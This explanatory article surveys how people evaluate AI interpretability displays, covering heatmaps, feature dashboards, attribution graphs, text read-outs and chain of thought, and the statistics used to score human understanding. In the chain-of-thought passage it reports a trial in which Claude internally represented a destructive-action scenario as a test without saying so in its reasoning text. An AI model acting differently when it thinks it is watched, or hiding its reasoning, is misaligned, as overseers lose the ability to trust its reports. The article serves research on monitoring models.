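# How well people judge whether explanation displays convey the internals of AI models

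## What does it mean for a display to convey a model's internals?

An explanation display is anything that developers or researchers show people to tell them how an AI model works or why it gave a particular output, such as a coloured overlay on a photograph or a paragraph of English about one step of a computation. People need displays because the models are neural networks, which hold and process only numbers. A language model converts words into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through a stack of layers, and turns the result back into words. Researchers call the lists in the middle activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-source chatbot model in which a single layer holds 5,120 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model's internals are its activations,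 the components that compute them and the causal effects of those components, and nobody can make sense of them just by looking.

An observer also can't safely guess the internals from behaviour, since a network and a person may solve the same problem in different ways. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might add and carry, but a small network that researchers trained on the task learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which they understood only in retrospect. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering a network as breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. A display usually presents the results of the first two steps, but often doesn't show whether anyone tested the hypotheses or how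 the tests went.

For every display, a person or an algorithm selects a few of the many quantities available in the model and translates them into colours, labels, arrows or sentences. Either step can go wrong without making the display look worse.

### The main kinds of display

A heatmap, or saliency map, displays a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, describe a well-known image classifier that learned to recognise huskies by the snow around them. A correct heatmap for that classifier would colour the snow and leave the dog pale. A viewer would see that the classifier relied on the snow, but not what it computed from it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat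 a heatmap as a set of claims about which parts of the input mattered. A researcher can check these claims by erasing the high-scoring parts and seeing whether the output changes.

A feature dashboard is a page about one unit of a network, showing the inputs that activate the unit most and usually a short label. The unit may be a neuron or a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to rebuild each of the first network's activations from a few active units, and each feature is a direction in those activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. They illustrated each feature with excerpts from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. One feature is labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" because every excerpt shown for it mentions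 the bridge. Its weaker activations also cover similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. A forum critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, goes further, claiming that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active. Both descriptions can be true. Templeton and colleagues put a larger random sample one click away, but the label and the visible excerpts come from the strongest activations.

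An attribution graph is a diagram of features and their estimated influence on one another for a single output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". However, the graph describes a replacement model that only approximates the original, and the researchers prune it, group the remaining nodes by hand and name the groups. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are success cases.

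A text read-out is a model's description, in ordinary language, of what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make read-outs with two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short text. The second receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, and the trained systems recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The read-out at the end of that line already contained "rabbit", the word the model then used to end the second line.

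Text can get a high reconstruction score without being readable or true. The read-outs are in good English largely because the researchers first trained both copies on summaries from another Claude model, so their fluency is not evidence about the activation. The read-out with the rabbit also attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, presents that phrase as made up.

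Reasoning text, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. It seems the easiest display to follow, but unlike the others, it is not read from the activations. The model generates it word by word, the same way it generates the answer, so whether it shows the internals has to be tested. Anthropic gives one reason to doubt that it does. In a trial of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files, text read-outs indicated 16 per cent of the time that the model represented the situation as a test, although the model never wrote anything to that effect. Both displays are fallible, so the mismatch alone cannot settle which is right.

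### Gauges for AI systems

Most of these displays serve researchers. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) proposes that AI chatbots should have a dashboard for everyone else, just as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. The dashboard would sit beside the conversation and report the model's internal state in real time. It might show the User Model, the network's representation of the person in the conversation, with features such as age or gender. It might also show the System Model, the network's representation of itself, such as whether it is producing fiction or fact.

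The proposal depends on the hypothesis that networks contain interpretable models of parts of their world. Viégas and Wattenberg regard this hypothesis as unsettled and call their argument "tentative and untested". They expect the choice of features to be the most important design decision, because a complicated system will hold far more than a screen can show. They also do not require the display to be perfect. A Tesla's display sometimes shows neighbouring cars jumping between lanes, which usefully reminds the driver that the car's picture of the road is fallible. But the comparison is limited because a chatbot's user cannot see the activations, whereas a driver can look through the windscreen and see that the other cars are standing still.

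Chen and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, built a dashboard of this kind a year later. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from an activation, to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The 19 people who tried the dashboard liked it, and their wish to see the user model averaged 6.11 on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the estimates, except those of socioeconomic status, with what participants reported about themselves. Agreement reached 78 per cent after six turns of conversation.

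That figure concerns the person, but the dashboard is meant to show the model. The dashboard showed one male participant as a woman, which was wrong about him but apparently right about the model, since the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him. Ten participants tied their trust in the chatbot to whether the dashboard described them correctly. A panel that repeated each user's true age and gender would have passed that check even if it had no connection to the model's activations.

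Evidence about the model had to come from a separate experiment, in which Chen and colleagues shifted the activations along the directions their probes had found and checked whether the answers changed. Using the probes trained for reading traits, and GPT-4 to judge the answers, they found the expected change on 80 to 93 per cent of questions, depending on the trait.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

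Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness, also called correctness, is how closely a display matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the display seems to a reader. A display can have either without the other. For example, if developers add a component that explains a model's decisions, and train it on explanations that people wrote, its texts will resemble a person's reasons but may not match the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, will take the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge has little reason to look further.

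They conclude that researchers should not ask people whether an explanation is faithful. A person who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so human judgements of its quality measure plausibility. This argument is hard to fault for people who only look at a display, but it applies less to someone who can check the explanation independently, for instance by changing the input and watching the output.

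A display can help people with a practical task without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine heatmaps that mark random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would find the heatmaps that mark content words more convincing, so they would rely on the model when it was right. They would do better with the heatmaps than without them, even though every heatmap would be wrong about what drove the output.

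Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so it will misdescribe the model on some inputs, and a researcher who looks for a counterexample will find one. They prefer a graded measure of how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. A crude measure of this kind is the share of a display's statements that are true of the model.

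### From the model to the display, and from the display to the reader

A display conveys something about a model only if it matches the model and the reader understands the display. Rizzo and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of an explanation, which combines evidence from the model with a person's interpretation of that evidence. A reader comprehends a display when they are right about its content.

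Readers can misunderstand a display even when it is faithful by construction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text classifiers in which one component highlights some words and another makes the prediction from those words alone. The pattern of highlights may itself convey the prediction, though readers will naturally assume that the prediction depends on what the highlighted words mean. On one set of film reviews, a separate classifier given only the positions of the highlights correctly predicted a model's output 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Nothing in the design rules out the model's use of this pattern, but the experiment does not prove that the model used it.

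Extraction accuracy is the share of questions about the model that a reader answers correctly with the display. It covers both links, and scoring it requires ground truth, the known correct answers about the model. A rating is the reader's own judgement of the display, for example of its clarity, usefulness or completeness. Raters can see the display and have some sense of having followed it, so the reader's link is the only one they can inspect directly. Even there, a feeling of understanding may be mistaken.

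A small calculation gives an idea of how much the hidden link matters. Take yes/no questions about a model, such as whether its answer "Austin" passed through a representation of Texas. Let *f* be the share of questions on which the display is right about the model, and *c* the share on which readers read the display correctly. Assume that the two kinds of error are independent and that each flips the answer. Readers then end up right when both links hold, and also when both fail, because two flips cancel:

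extraction accuracy = *c* × *f* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *f*)

Readers understand display A 95 per cent of the time, but it is right about the model only 60 per cent of the time, so they are right about the model in 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 59 per cent of cases. Readers understand display B only 75 per cent of the time, but it is right 95 per cent of the time, so they are right about the model in 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5 per cent of cases. Readers learn less from display A, but people asked to rate clarity would presumably prefer it.

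The same formula can take another form:

extraction accuracy − 0.5 = 2 × (*c* − 0.5) × (*f* − 0.5)

The advantage over guessing is a product of two factors, one for the display's accuracy and one for its clarity, so improving clarity alone can raise scores only so far. Perfect comprehension would lift display A from 59 to 60 per cent. To match B at its present clarity, A would have to be right about the model 75 per cent of the time. If a display is right only half the time, as with a sham display that carries no information about the model in question, readers score 50 per cent however well they understand it. If it is right less than half the time, greater clarity lowers their scores. When a display is right 40 per cent of the time, readers who understand it 75 per cent of the time score 45 per cent, and raising their comprehension to 95 per cent reduces that to 41 per cent.

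In practice, the errors may not be independent. A reader who knows the subject may doubt a false statement that sounds odd and misread it as something closer to the truth, which raises extraction accuracy above the formula's result. This doesn't happen when the false statement sounds plausible. When a question has many possible answers, a second error will seldom undo the first, so accuracy falls towards the product of the two shares, which is 57 per cent for A and 71 per cent for B.

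## How is it tested whether people read a display accurately?

Researchers measure extraction accuracy with several kinds of question. A score of 70 per cent can be good on one kind and poor on another, because people can often answer well without the display, and even someone who read the display perfectly would get some questions wrong.

### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, people see an input and predict what the model will output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave this task to 200 people. On each trial, they saw a wavy line under a heatmap and predicted whether an AI would put the line in class A or class B. A peak (class A) or a valley (class B) somewhere along the line decided the class, and the rest was random wobble with peaks and valleys of similar size. The heatmap marked where to look but not which class to choose,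 so participants also had to read the line. They practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Their score was the share of those last 20 predictions that matched the AI's answers.

Both classes were equally common, so guessing gives 50 per cent on average. But with only 20 trials, about 6 per cent of people who guess every time will get 14 or more right. One person's score of 70 per cent is therefore weak evidence that they learned anything, so researchers have to rely on group averages.

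Forward simulation is uninformative if the display already contains the answer. LIME, for example, approximates a model around one input with a weighted sum, and its displays can include the predicted output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) therefore showed people explanations for one set of inputs and tested them on another. Their 32 undergraduate participants worked with models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations. Without looking back at these, they predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions for the same new inputs. Hase and Bansal attributed the change in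 accuracy between the two rounds to the explanations. Some participants had trouble remembering what they had learned, so the scores partly reflect memory.

People can also predict a good model's outputs by doing its task well, without knowing anything about the model. The film-review model was right 81 per cent of the time, so anyone who judged every review correctly would match it 81 per cent of the time. Hase and Bansal removed this shortcut by selecting equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions in each class, so that a person who always gives the true label scores 50 per cent.

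In counterfactual simulation, people see an input and the model's output for it, and then predict the output for an edited version. Hase and Bansal chose the edits so that half of them left the prediction unchanged, which means guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. One review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model classified it as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept the words "funny moment". LIME's display gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights, which suggested that the prediction would stay positive, and it did. Three of six responses were correct before people saw the explanations, and five of six were correct with LIME or with a method that shows a similar example.

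Sometimes the display doesn't indicate what the model will predict after an edit. For one sentence, Anchor, a method that states a condition under which a prediction should hold, listed the presence of "bittersweet" as that condition. The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed other words too, so even someone who understood the display perfectly could only guess the model's new prediction.

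### Scoring explanations in ordinary language

Counterfactual simulation also works for explanations that a model writes about its own answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find. The explanation could be correct about Morocco and still lead readers to predict GPT-4's other answers wrongly.

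To score such an explanation, a language model first writes several related questions. People then decide which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each one. They set aside the questions for which it implies nothing, such as whether it is easy to find a café in Casablanca. The researchers put the remaining questions to the model and calculate two scores:

precision = questions on which the model answers as the reader inferred ÷ questions for which the reader inferred an answer

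generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

If readers infer that GPT-4 will answer "yes" about both pork belly and pepperoni pizza, but GPT-4 answers "yes" only about the pizza, precision is one half. One of the similarity measures that Chen, Zhong and colleagues use divides the number of words two questions share by the number of different words in both, ignoring common words such as "is" and "to". The questions "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it difficult to find a pepperoni pizza in Casablanca?" share two words out of eight, so their similarity is 0.25 and generality is 0.75. Precision alone could give a narrow explanation a high score for being right about a few nearly identical questions.

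Readers do not always agree on what an explanation implies. One explanation compared the average lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some annotators thought it implied an answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, since it suggests that the model compares lifespans, while others thought it implied nothing because it mentions neither animal. Chen, Zhong and colleagues told annotators to treat the task as logical entailment and to use common sense only where the explanation left a gap, but agreement was still only moderate on factual questions. Precision therefore depends on the reader as well as the explanation, and a reader who sets aside every doubtful question may produce a higher score than one who answers them.

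### Choosing inputs, finding faults and judging statements

A forced choice between two inputs suits feature dashboards better, because a single feature has an activation but gives no answer for people to predict. Participants study the dashboard and then see two new texts, one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly or not at all. They choose the text they think activates it more, and their choice is checked against the measured activations. Chance is 50 per cent, but the difficulty depends on the pair. Anyone who has read the label "Golden Gate Bridge" can choose correctly between a text about the bridge and a cake recipe. A choice between texts about two other San Francisco landmarks would test whether people know which related topics also activate the feature.

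Overseers are more likely to want to know whether something is wrong with a model. To test whether people can tell this from a display, researchers build a known fault into a model and ask people to find it. If half the models are faulty and people only have to say which ones, guessing would score about 50 per cent. The test must include models without a fault, because otherwise a person who called every model faulty would score 100 per cent. If people have to describe the fault in their own words, guessing would score close to zero, but someone must decide how close an answer has to be to count as correct.

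In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) set up a test of this kind with two networks, only one of which they had trained on toxic comments. They used another language model, Qwen3-14B, to simulate human decisions. It saw an input together with the one to five SAE features that mattered most, and judged whether the network had been trained on toxic comments. The experiment shows how to build such a test, but doesn't measure how well people would do on it.

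True/false statements can test whether people understand a display separately from whether they understand the model. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people four kinds of display for models that predict a person's risk of disease. For each display, participants judged two statements, one that the display settled and one that it left open, as true, false or impossible to infer. For example, a bar chart of how much each measurement matters shows whether glucose matters most. It does not show whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk, so the only correct answer to a statement about that is "cannot infer". A participant with some medical knowledge might answer "true", which would be wrong about what the display shows even if the statement is true of the model.

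A reader who chooses at random among the three answers scores 33 per cent on average. A reader who always chooses "cannot infer" scores 50 per cent overall, because that answer is right for every open statement and wrong for every settled one. Open and settled statements therefore need separate scores.

### Where the right answers come from

When a test asks people to predict a model's output, researchers can check the answers by running the model, whatever its size. But people may predict the output correctly without knowing what produced it, as did almost half of the participants who scored at least 80 per cent with Baer and colleagues' fully correct heatmaps. A wider objection is that predicting a model's output is a poor stand-in for the decisions people make with its help. Questions about the model's internals need another source of ground truth.

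One way to test whether people read a display accurately is to use a model simple enough to read directly. Xuan and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, and a decision tree, which asks a short series of questions. Their displays were faithful by construction, so any mistake about a display came from the reader. But one model used seven measurements and the other only three, so both were far simpler than a language model, which has thousands of activations for each token.

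Baer and colleagues simulated the AI instead of using a real model. They wrote the rule, generated lines that followed it, and presented the resulting classes as an AI's decisions. This let them make the heatmap overlap the decisive stretch of line by exactly 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, which is impossible with a real model whose workings are unknown. They acknowledge that real attribution methods may make other kinds of error, such as noisy or systematically biased highlighting. Their simulated AI was also always right, so a heatmap that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. By contrast, a heatmap that is correct about the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow can look wrong to anyone who knows dogs.

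Researchers can use made-up tasks to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe studies in which people predicted the food preferences of aliens. They note that such tasks are easy for lay people and let researchers control for confounding factors, but that the results may not generalise to real applications.

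Planting a rule in a trained network is a compromise. Researchers might, for instance, put a watermark on every training photograph of a husky and then ask people whether the classifier uses it. The internals are those of a real network, but the network may not have learned the intended rule. It could classify huskies accurately by relying on the snow in the photographs instead. The researchers therefore have to remove the watermark and check that the output changes. Otherwise, they may mark correct answers as wrong. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

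Interventions provide ground truth about the model that people actually want to understand. For instance, researchers swapped Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features for California ones, which gave them evidence for scoring a reader's claim that the answer "Austin" depended on Texas. However, an intervention can push activations to values that they never reach in normal use, and the result may then reveal little about the model's ordinary behaviour. Finding no effect is also weaker evidence than finding one, because a second route through the network may take over when researchers disable the first.

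### What people can do without the display

The most important comparison is with people who have no display. Before seeing any explanations, Hase and Bansal's participants predicted the model's output correctly 63 per cent of the time for film reviews and 71 per cent for income records. People who reached 72 per cent on the income records with a display would therefore have learned almost nothing from it, even though they scored well above chance. Accuracy on the income records rose by 11 percentage points after participants saw LIME explanations, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2 to 20. Some of that rise might have come from seeing the 16 examples a second time, as no group saw them again without explanations.

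Researchers need a sham display to test whether people benefit from the information in a display or merely from having one, because a no-display baseline cannot separate the two. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged, with help from an AI, whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Compared with no explanation, heatmaps from LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95 per cent interval 7 to 13), and heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The intervals overlap considerably, so most of the benefit may have had nothing to do with what the real heatmaps revealed. The participants were judging the reviews, not the model, but the same could happen in a test about a model's internals.

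Every participant in Baer and colleagues' experiment had a heatmap, so near-chance scores among people with poor heatmaps could mean either that the heatmaps were useless or that they drew attention away from the right place. A group shown the lines without a heatmap would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

Researchers can also use deliberately bad displays to check the scoring method. Chen, Zhong and colleagues took questions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had answered correctly and made the models explain answers they had not chosen. If those explanations had scored as well as the ordinary ones, the scoring method would have been too insensitive to compare explanations.

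### What an ideal reader could do with it

A low score may mean that people read the display badly, or that the display contained little information. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) separate these possibilities by calculating the score of an ideal reader who knows how often each situation occurs and draws every valid inference from the chart.

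One example is a weather forecast for someone who must decide whether to salt a car park. They lose 100 points if they leave it unsalted and the temperature drops below freezing, and 10 points if they salt it and the temperature doesn't. They lose no points otherwise. The expected low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies, so the chance of freezing is 0.6, 4.8, 10.6 or 15.9 per cent. These four chances occur equally often and average about 8 per cent.

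Without a forecast, the best policy is never to salt, which loses 7.96 points on average. Wu and colleagues call this score the rational baseline. Salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above about 9 per cent, so an ideal reader who can see the uncertainty salts on the two riskier kinds of day and loses 5.69 points on average. This score is the rational benchmark, and no reader can do better on average. The difference of 2.27 points is the value of the information. A chart that shows only the expected temperature has no value in this task, however clear it is, because it shows 5°C every day.

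Suppose that real participants lost 6.90 points on average. They would have gained 1.06 of the 2.27 points available, or 47 per cent. If participants receive a dollar per decision, less one cent for every point lost, the ideal reader earns 94.3 cents and a sensible person who ignores the chart earns 92.0. With so small a difference in pay, poor results might reflect a lack of interest.

Wu and colleagues also distinguish failing to get information from a chart from failing to use it. A group that misreads the scale and salts on exactly the wrong days would score very badly, but an ideal agent who saw only their decisions could reach the benchmark by doing the opposite. This group picked up the relevant difference between the charts, and a better legend might be enough to help them. A group that salts at random has picked up nothing. Both groups could score below the rational baseline, so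 researchers have to look at how decisions vary with the true state to tell them apart.

In a yes/no test about a model, the rational baseline is the score for always giving the more common answer. This is 50 per cent only if both answers are equally common. If 70 per cent of the models in a fault-finding test are healthy, always saying "healthy" scores 70 per cent. The highest achievable score may also be below 100 per cent, even with a perfect heatmap. Baer and colleagues note, for example, that random fluctuations could partly mask the decisive peak or valley.

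Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation is useless to an ideal reader who already has the input and output, if a fixed procedure derives the explanation from them. Such an explanation can only help people who would otherwise use the input and output poorly. This result fits the hotel reviews well, but it seems to fit questions about internals less well, because a display of activations may contain measurements that nobody could work out from one input and output. In the test with the toxic comments, three SAE features contained nearly all the information that an ideal reader could use. The simulated reader gained only 2 percentage points in accuracy from three features and 4 points from five, so it left most of that information unused.

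### How researchers collect ratings

Ratings can't be checked against the model, because nothing in it makes 5 the correct answer to a question about clarity. Hase and Bansal asked participants to answer "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7, and told them to ignore whether the prediction was right. Xuan and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed, also from 1 to 7, with statements that the display was easy to understand and sufficiently detailed. They also asked how confident participants were in each answer, from 0 to 100. Confidence, unlike a rating, can be checked against how often the answers are right, since people who are 80 per cent confident should be right about 80 per cent of the time.

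The most common questionnaire is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues introduced in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces a version with eight statements, which people rate on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The first is "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works." Others state that the explanations are detailed enough, appear complete, are useful for the intended goals, and let the reader judge when to trust the model. Readers can report a feeling about all of these, but they would need to know what an explanation leaves out to know whether it is complete.

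*XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), which reviews questionnaires for explainable AI, describes the scale as designed with psychometric theory, the theory of measuring mental states. But Baer and colleagues write that nobody has validated it psychometrically, although it is widely used. They used five statements from what they describe as a seven-item version, leaving out two that assume people know how to use the model or how accurate it is. Studies that use the scale may therefore have asked different questions.

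A scale is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable, in one sense, if people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. Researchers usually check this kind of reliability with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. The five statements in Baer and colleagues' experiment correlated strongly with one another, at 0.65 to 0.83, so they seem to measure something consistently, but that could be a general liking for the display. Even if the scale were a valid measure of satisfaction, it would capture only a feeling of understanding.

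### Whether ratings track accuracy depends on the comparison

Researchers can test whether readers who give higher ratings also score higher, or whether a given reader scores higher on the displays they rate more highly. They can also compare formats, such as heatmaps and written explanations, to see whether the one with the better average rating produces the better average score. A developer choosing a format needs this last comparison, while an overseer who finds one particular display convincing needs the comparison between individual displays.

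Readers who rate a format higher can be more accurate with it, even when the format with the higher average rating is read less accurately. Suppose two readers rate format A at 5 and 7 and score 50 and 70 per cent with it. They rate format B at 3 and 5 and score 60 and 80 per cent. Within each format, the reader who gives the higher rating is more accurate. However, format A has the higher average rating, 6 against 4, and the lower average accuracy, 60 per cent against 70, so a developer who chose the higher-rated format would choose the one these readers read less accurately.

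Readers also use rating scales differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 6. Hase and Bansal therefore analysed their data with the original ratings and again with ratings adjusted for each person's average and spread. Baer and colleagues asked for ratings once, at the end, and showed each person heatmaps of only one level of correctness. Their data can show whether more satisfied readers were more accurate, but not whether a reader could tell a better heatmap from a worse one.

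Mixing faithful and unfaithful displays can also lower the correlation between readers' ratings and their accuracy. For example, readers might rate three faithful displays 6, 5 and 4, and score 90, 80 and 70 per cent on yes/no questions when using them, a correlation of 1.0. They might also give ratings of 6, 5 and 4 to three unfaithful displays that look just as good but contain no information about the model, and score 50 per cent with each. Over all six displays, the correlation would be only about 0.25.

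Both figures are correct. The first applies when someone already knows that the displays are faithful, and the second when the display could be any of the six. A researcher who tested only faithful displays would report that ratings are an excellent guide to accuracy, but an overseer who could not check the displays would be wrong to rely on that finding. No correlation can be calculated for the three unfaithful displays alone, because accuracy never varies. Baer and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern in their own ratings.

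The pooled correlation depends on whether readers notice that something is wrong. If they had rated the unfaithful displays 3, 2 and 1, the correlation across all six displays would have been about 0.94, even with their accuracy on each display unchanged.

### Telling faithful displays from sham ones

To test whether people can tell if a display is faithful, researchers can show them a mixture of true and sham displays and ask them to judge each one. The useful measure is how much more often people accept the true displays than the sham ones. The share of true displays they accept is not informative by itself, since someone who accepts every display will accept all the true ones.

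The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, measures this difference separately from a general tendency to say yes:

d′ = z(share of true displays called faithful) − z(share of sham displays called faithful)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, where 50 per cent is 0 and 84 per cent is about 1. If people call 70 per cent of the true displays and 60 per cent of the sham ones faithful, d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.60) = 0.52 − 0.25, or about 0.27. A value of 0 would mean that they cannot tell the two apart. More suspicious readers who call 40 per cent of the true displays and 30 per cent of the sham ones faithful also have a d′ of about 0.27, so they tell the two apart equally well but call fewer displays faithful.

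A d′ of 0.27 is small. With 100 independent judgements each of true and sham displays, its 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.63, which includes zero, meaning no ability to tell them apart. If the estimate were exact and the same people saw a true and a sham display side by side, then under standard signal detection theory they would pick the true one about 58 per cent of the time.

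## Do people's ratings predict how well an explanation serves them?

Hase and Bansal collected ratings of explanations and measured whether the explanations helped people predict a model's output in the same experiment, so the two can be compared directly. They tested LIME, Anchor and three other methods: a prototype method that showed a similar example, a decision-boundary method that changed the input step by step until the prediction flipped, and a composite display that combined the other four. The participants completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. The table shows each method's average rating, on a scale of 1 to 7, and the change in people's accuracy after they saw its explanations.

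| Method | Film reviews: rating | Film reviews: change (points) | Income records: rating | Income records: change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |

Participants rated LIME highest in both domains, but it clearly helped them only on the income records. They rated the composite display second in both, though it made almost no difference on the income records. Across the five methods, the correlation between rating and improvement is about 0.5 in each domain. A correlation that size could easily arise by chance with only five methods, and each estimate of improvement is uncertain by roughly 9 to 13 points in either direction.

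Hase and Bansal also compared ratings of individual explanations with participants' accuracy. In the counterfactual test, participants rated an explanation of one of the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer (95 per cent interval, 640 responses). On income records, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3 (515 responses). They report no evidence that ratings predict correctness, but say they have not ruled out a link.

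The caveat matters because the intervals are wide. If the true figure were 5 points per step, readers would do about 15 points better with an explanation they rated 6 than with one they rated 3, and ratings would be quite useful. If it were −2.9, readers would do worse with the explanation they rated higher. The analysis also measures correct answers rather than improvement, so a correct answer counts in an explanation's favor even if the reader would have been right without it. This would tend to make any real relationship harder to detect.

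### When people have their own decision to make

People often have an AI advise them on a decision, but they rarely need to predict a classifier's output for its own sake. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results carry over between a prediction task and a decision task by giving people the same two kinds of explanation in both.

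Both tasks used 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI. The AI classified each plate by whether fat made up more than a certain share of its nutrients, and was right 75 per cent of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI classed as similar. The other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, which were sometimes wrong. On one plate, it misidentified apples and beets as avocados and bacon.

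In the prediction task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation, but 62 per cent of them preferred the AI that showed similar plates, and 58 per cent trusted it more.

In the decision task, 65 other people judged the fat content themselves after seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation. The preference was reversed, with 63 per cent choosing the AI that listed ingredients, 65 per cent trusting it more and 68 per cent finding it more helpful. When the AI's recommendation was correct, people were right 81 per cent of the time with ingredient lists and 78 per cent with similar plates, not a reliable difference. When the recommendation was wrong, they were right only 48 per cent of the time with the ingredient lists that most of them preferred, against 63 per cent with similar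 plates.

This drawback barely shows in the total scores because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the plates. Accuracy was about 73 per cent with ingredient lists and 74 per cent with similar plates. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had behaved the same way, the gap would have been 6 points. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report the same main results.

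### Is prediction a fair yardstick?

Buçinca and colleagues' second conclusion concerns researchers who measure explanations by forward simulation, which they call a proxy task, meaning an artificial task that stands in for the real one. A prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it and accept the recommendation. Participants in the prediction task found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people in the decision task avoided this effort by relying on the AI, and perhaps took the more demanding explanations as a sign of a more competent system.

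A follow-up fits this account. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made it hard to skip the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. But the group was small and made up mainly of graduate students in a laboratory, whereas the earlier participants were online workers.

The experiments are stronger evidence against relying on preferences than against relying on prediction scores. Prediction accuracy was the same for both kinds of explanation, and total accuracy on the decisions differed by no more than a point or two. But the prediction task did not reveal the 15-point difference in accuracy on decisions where the AI was wrong. When the AI's explanations were wrong, people predicted its decision about equally badly with similar plates (40 per cent) and with ingredient lists (41 per cent). Besides the task,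 the two experiments also differed in their participants and slightly in the wording of the explanations.

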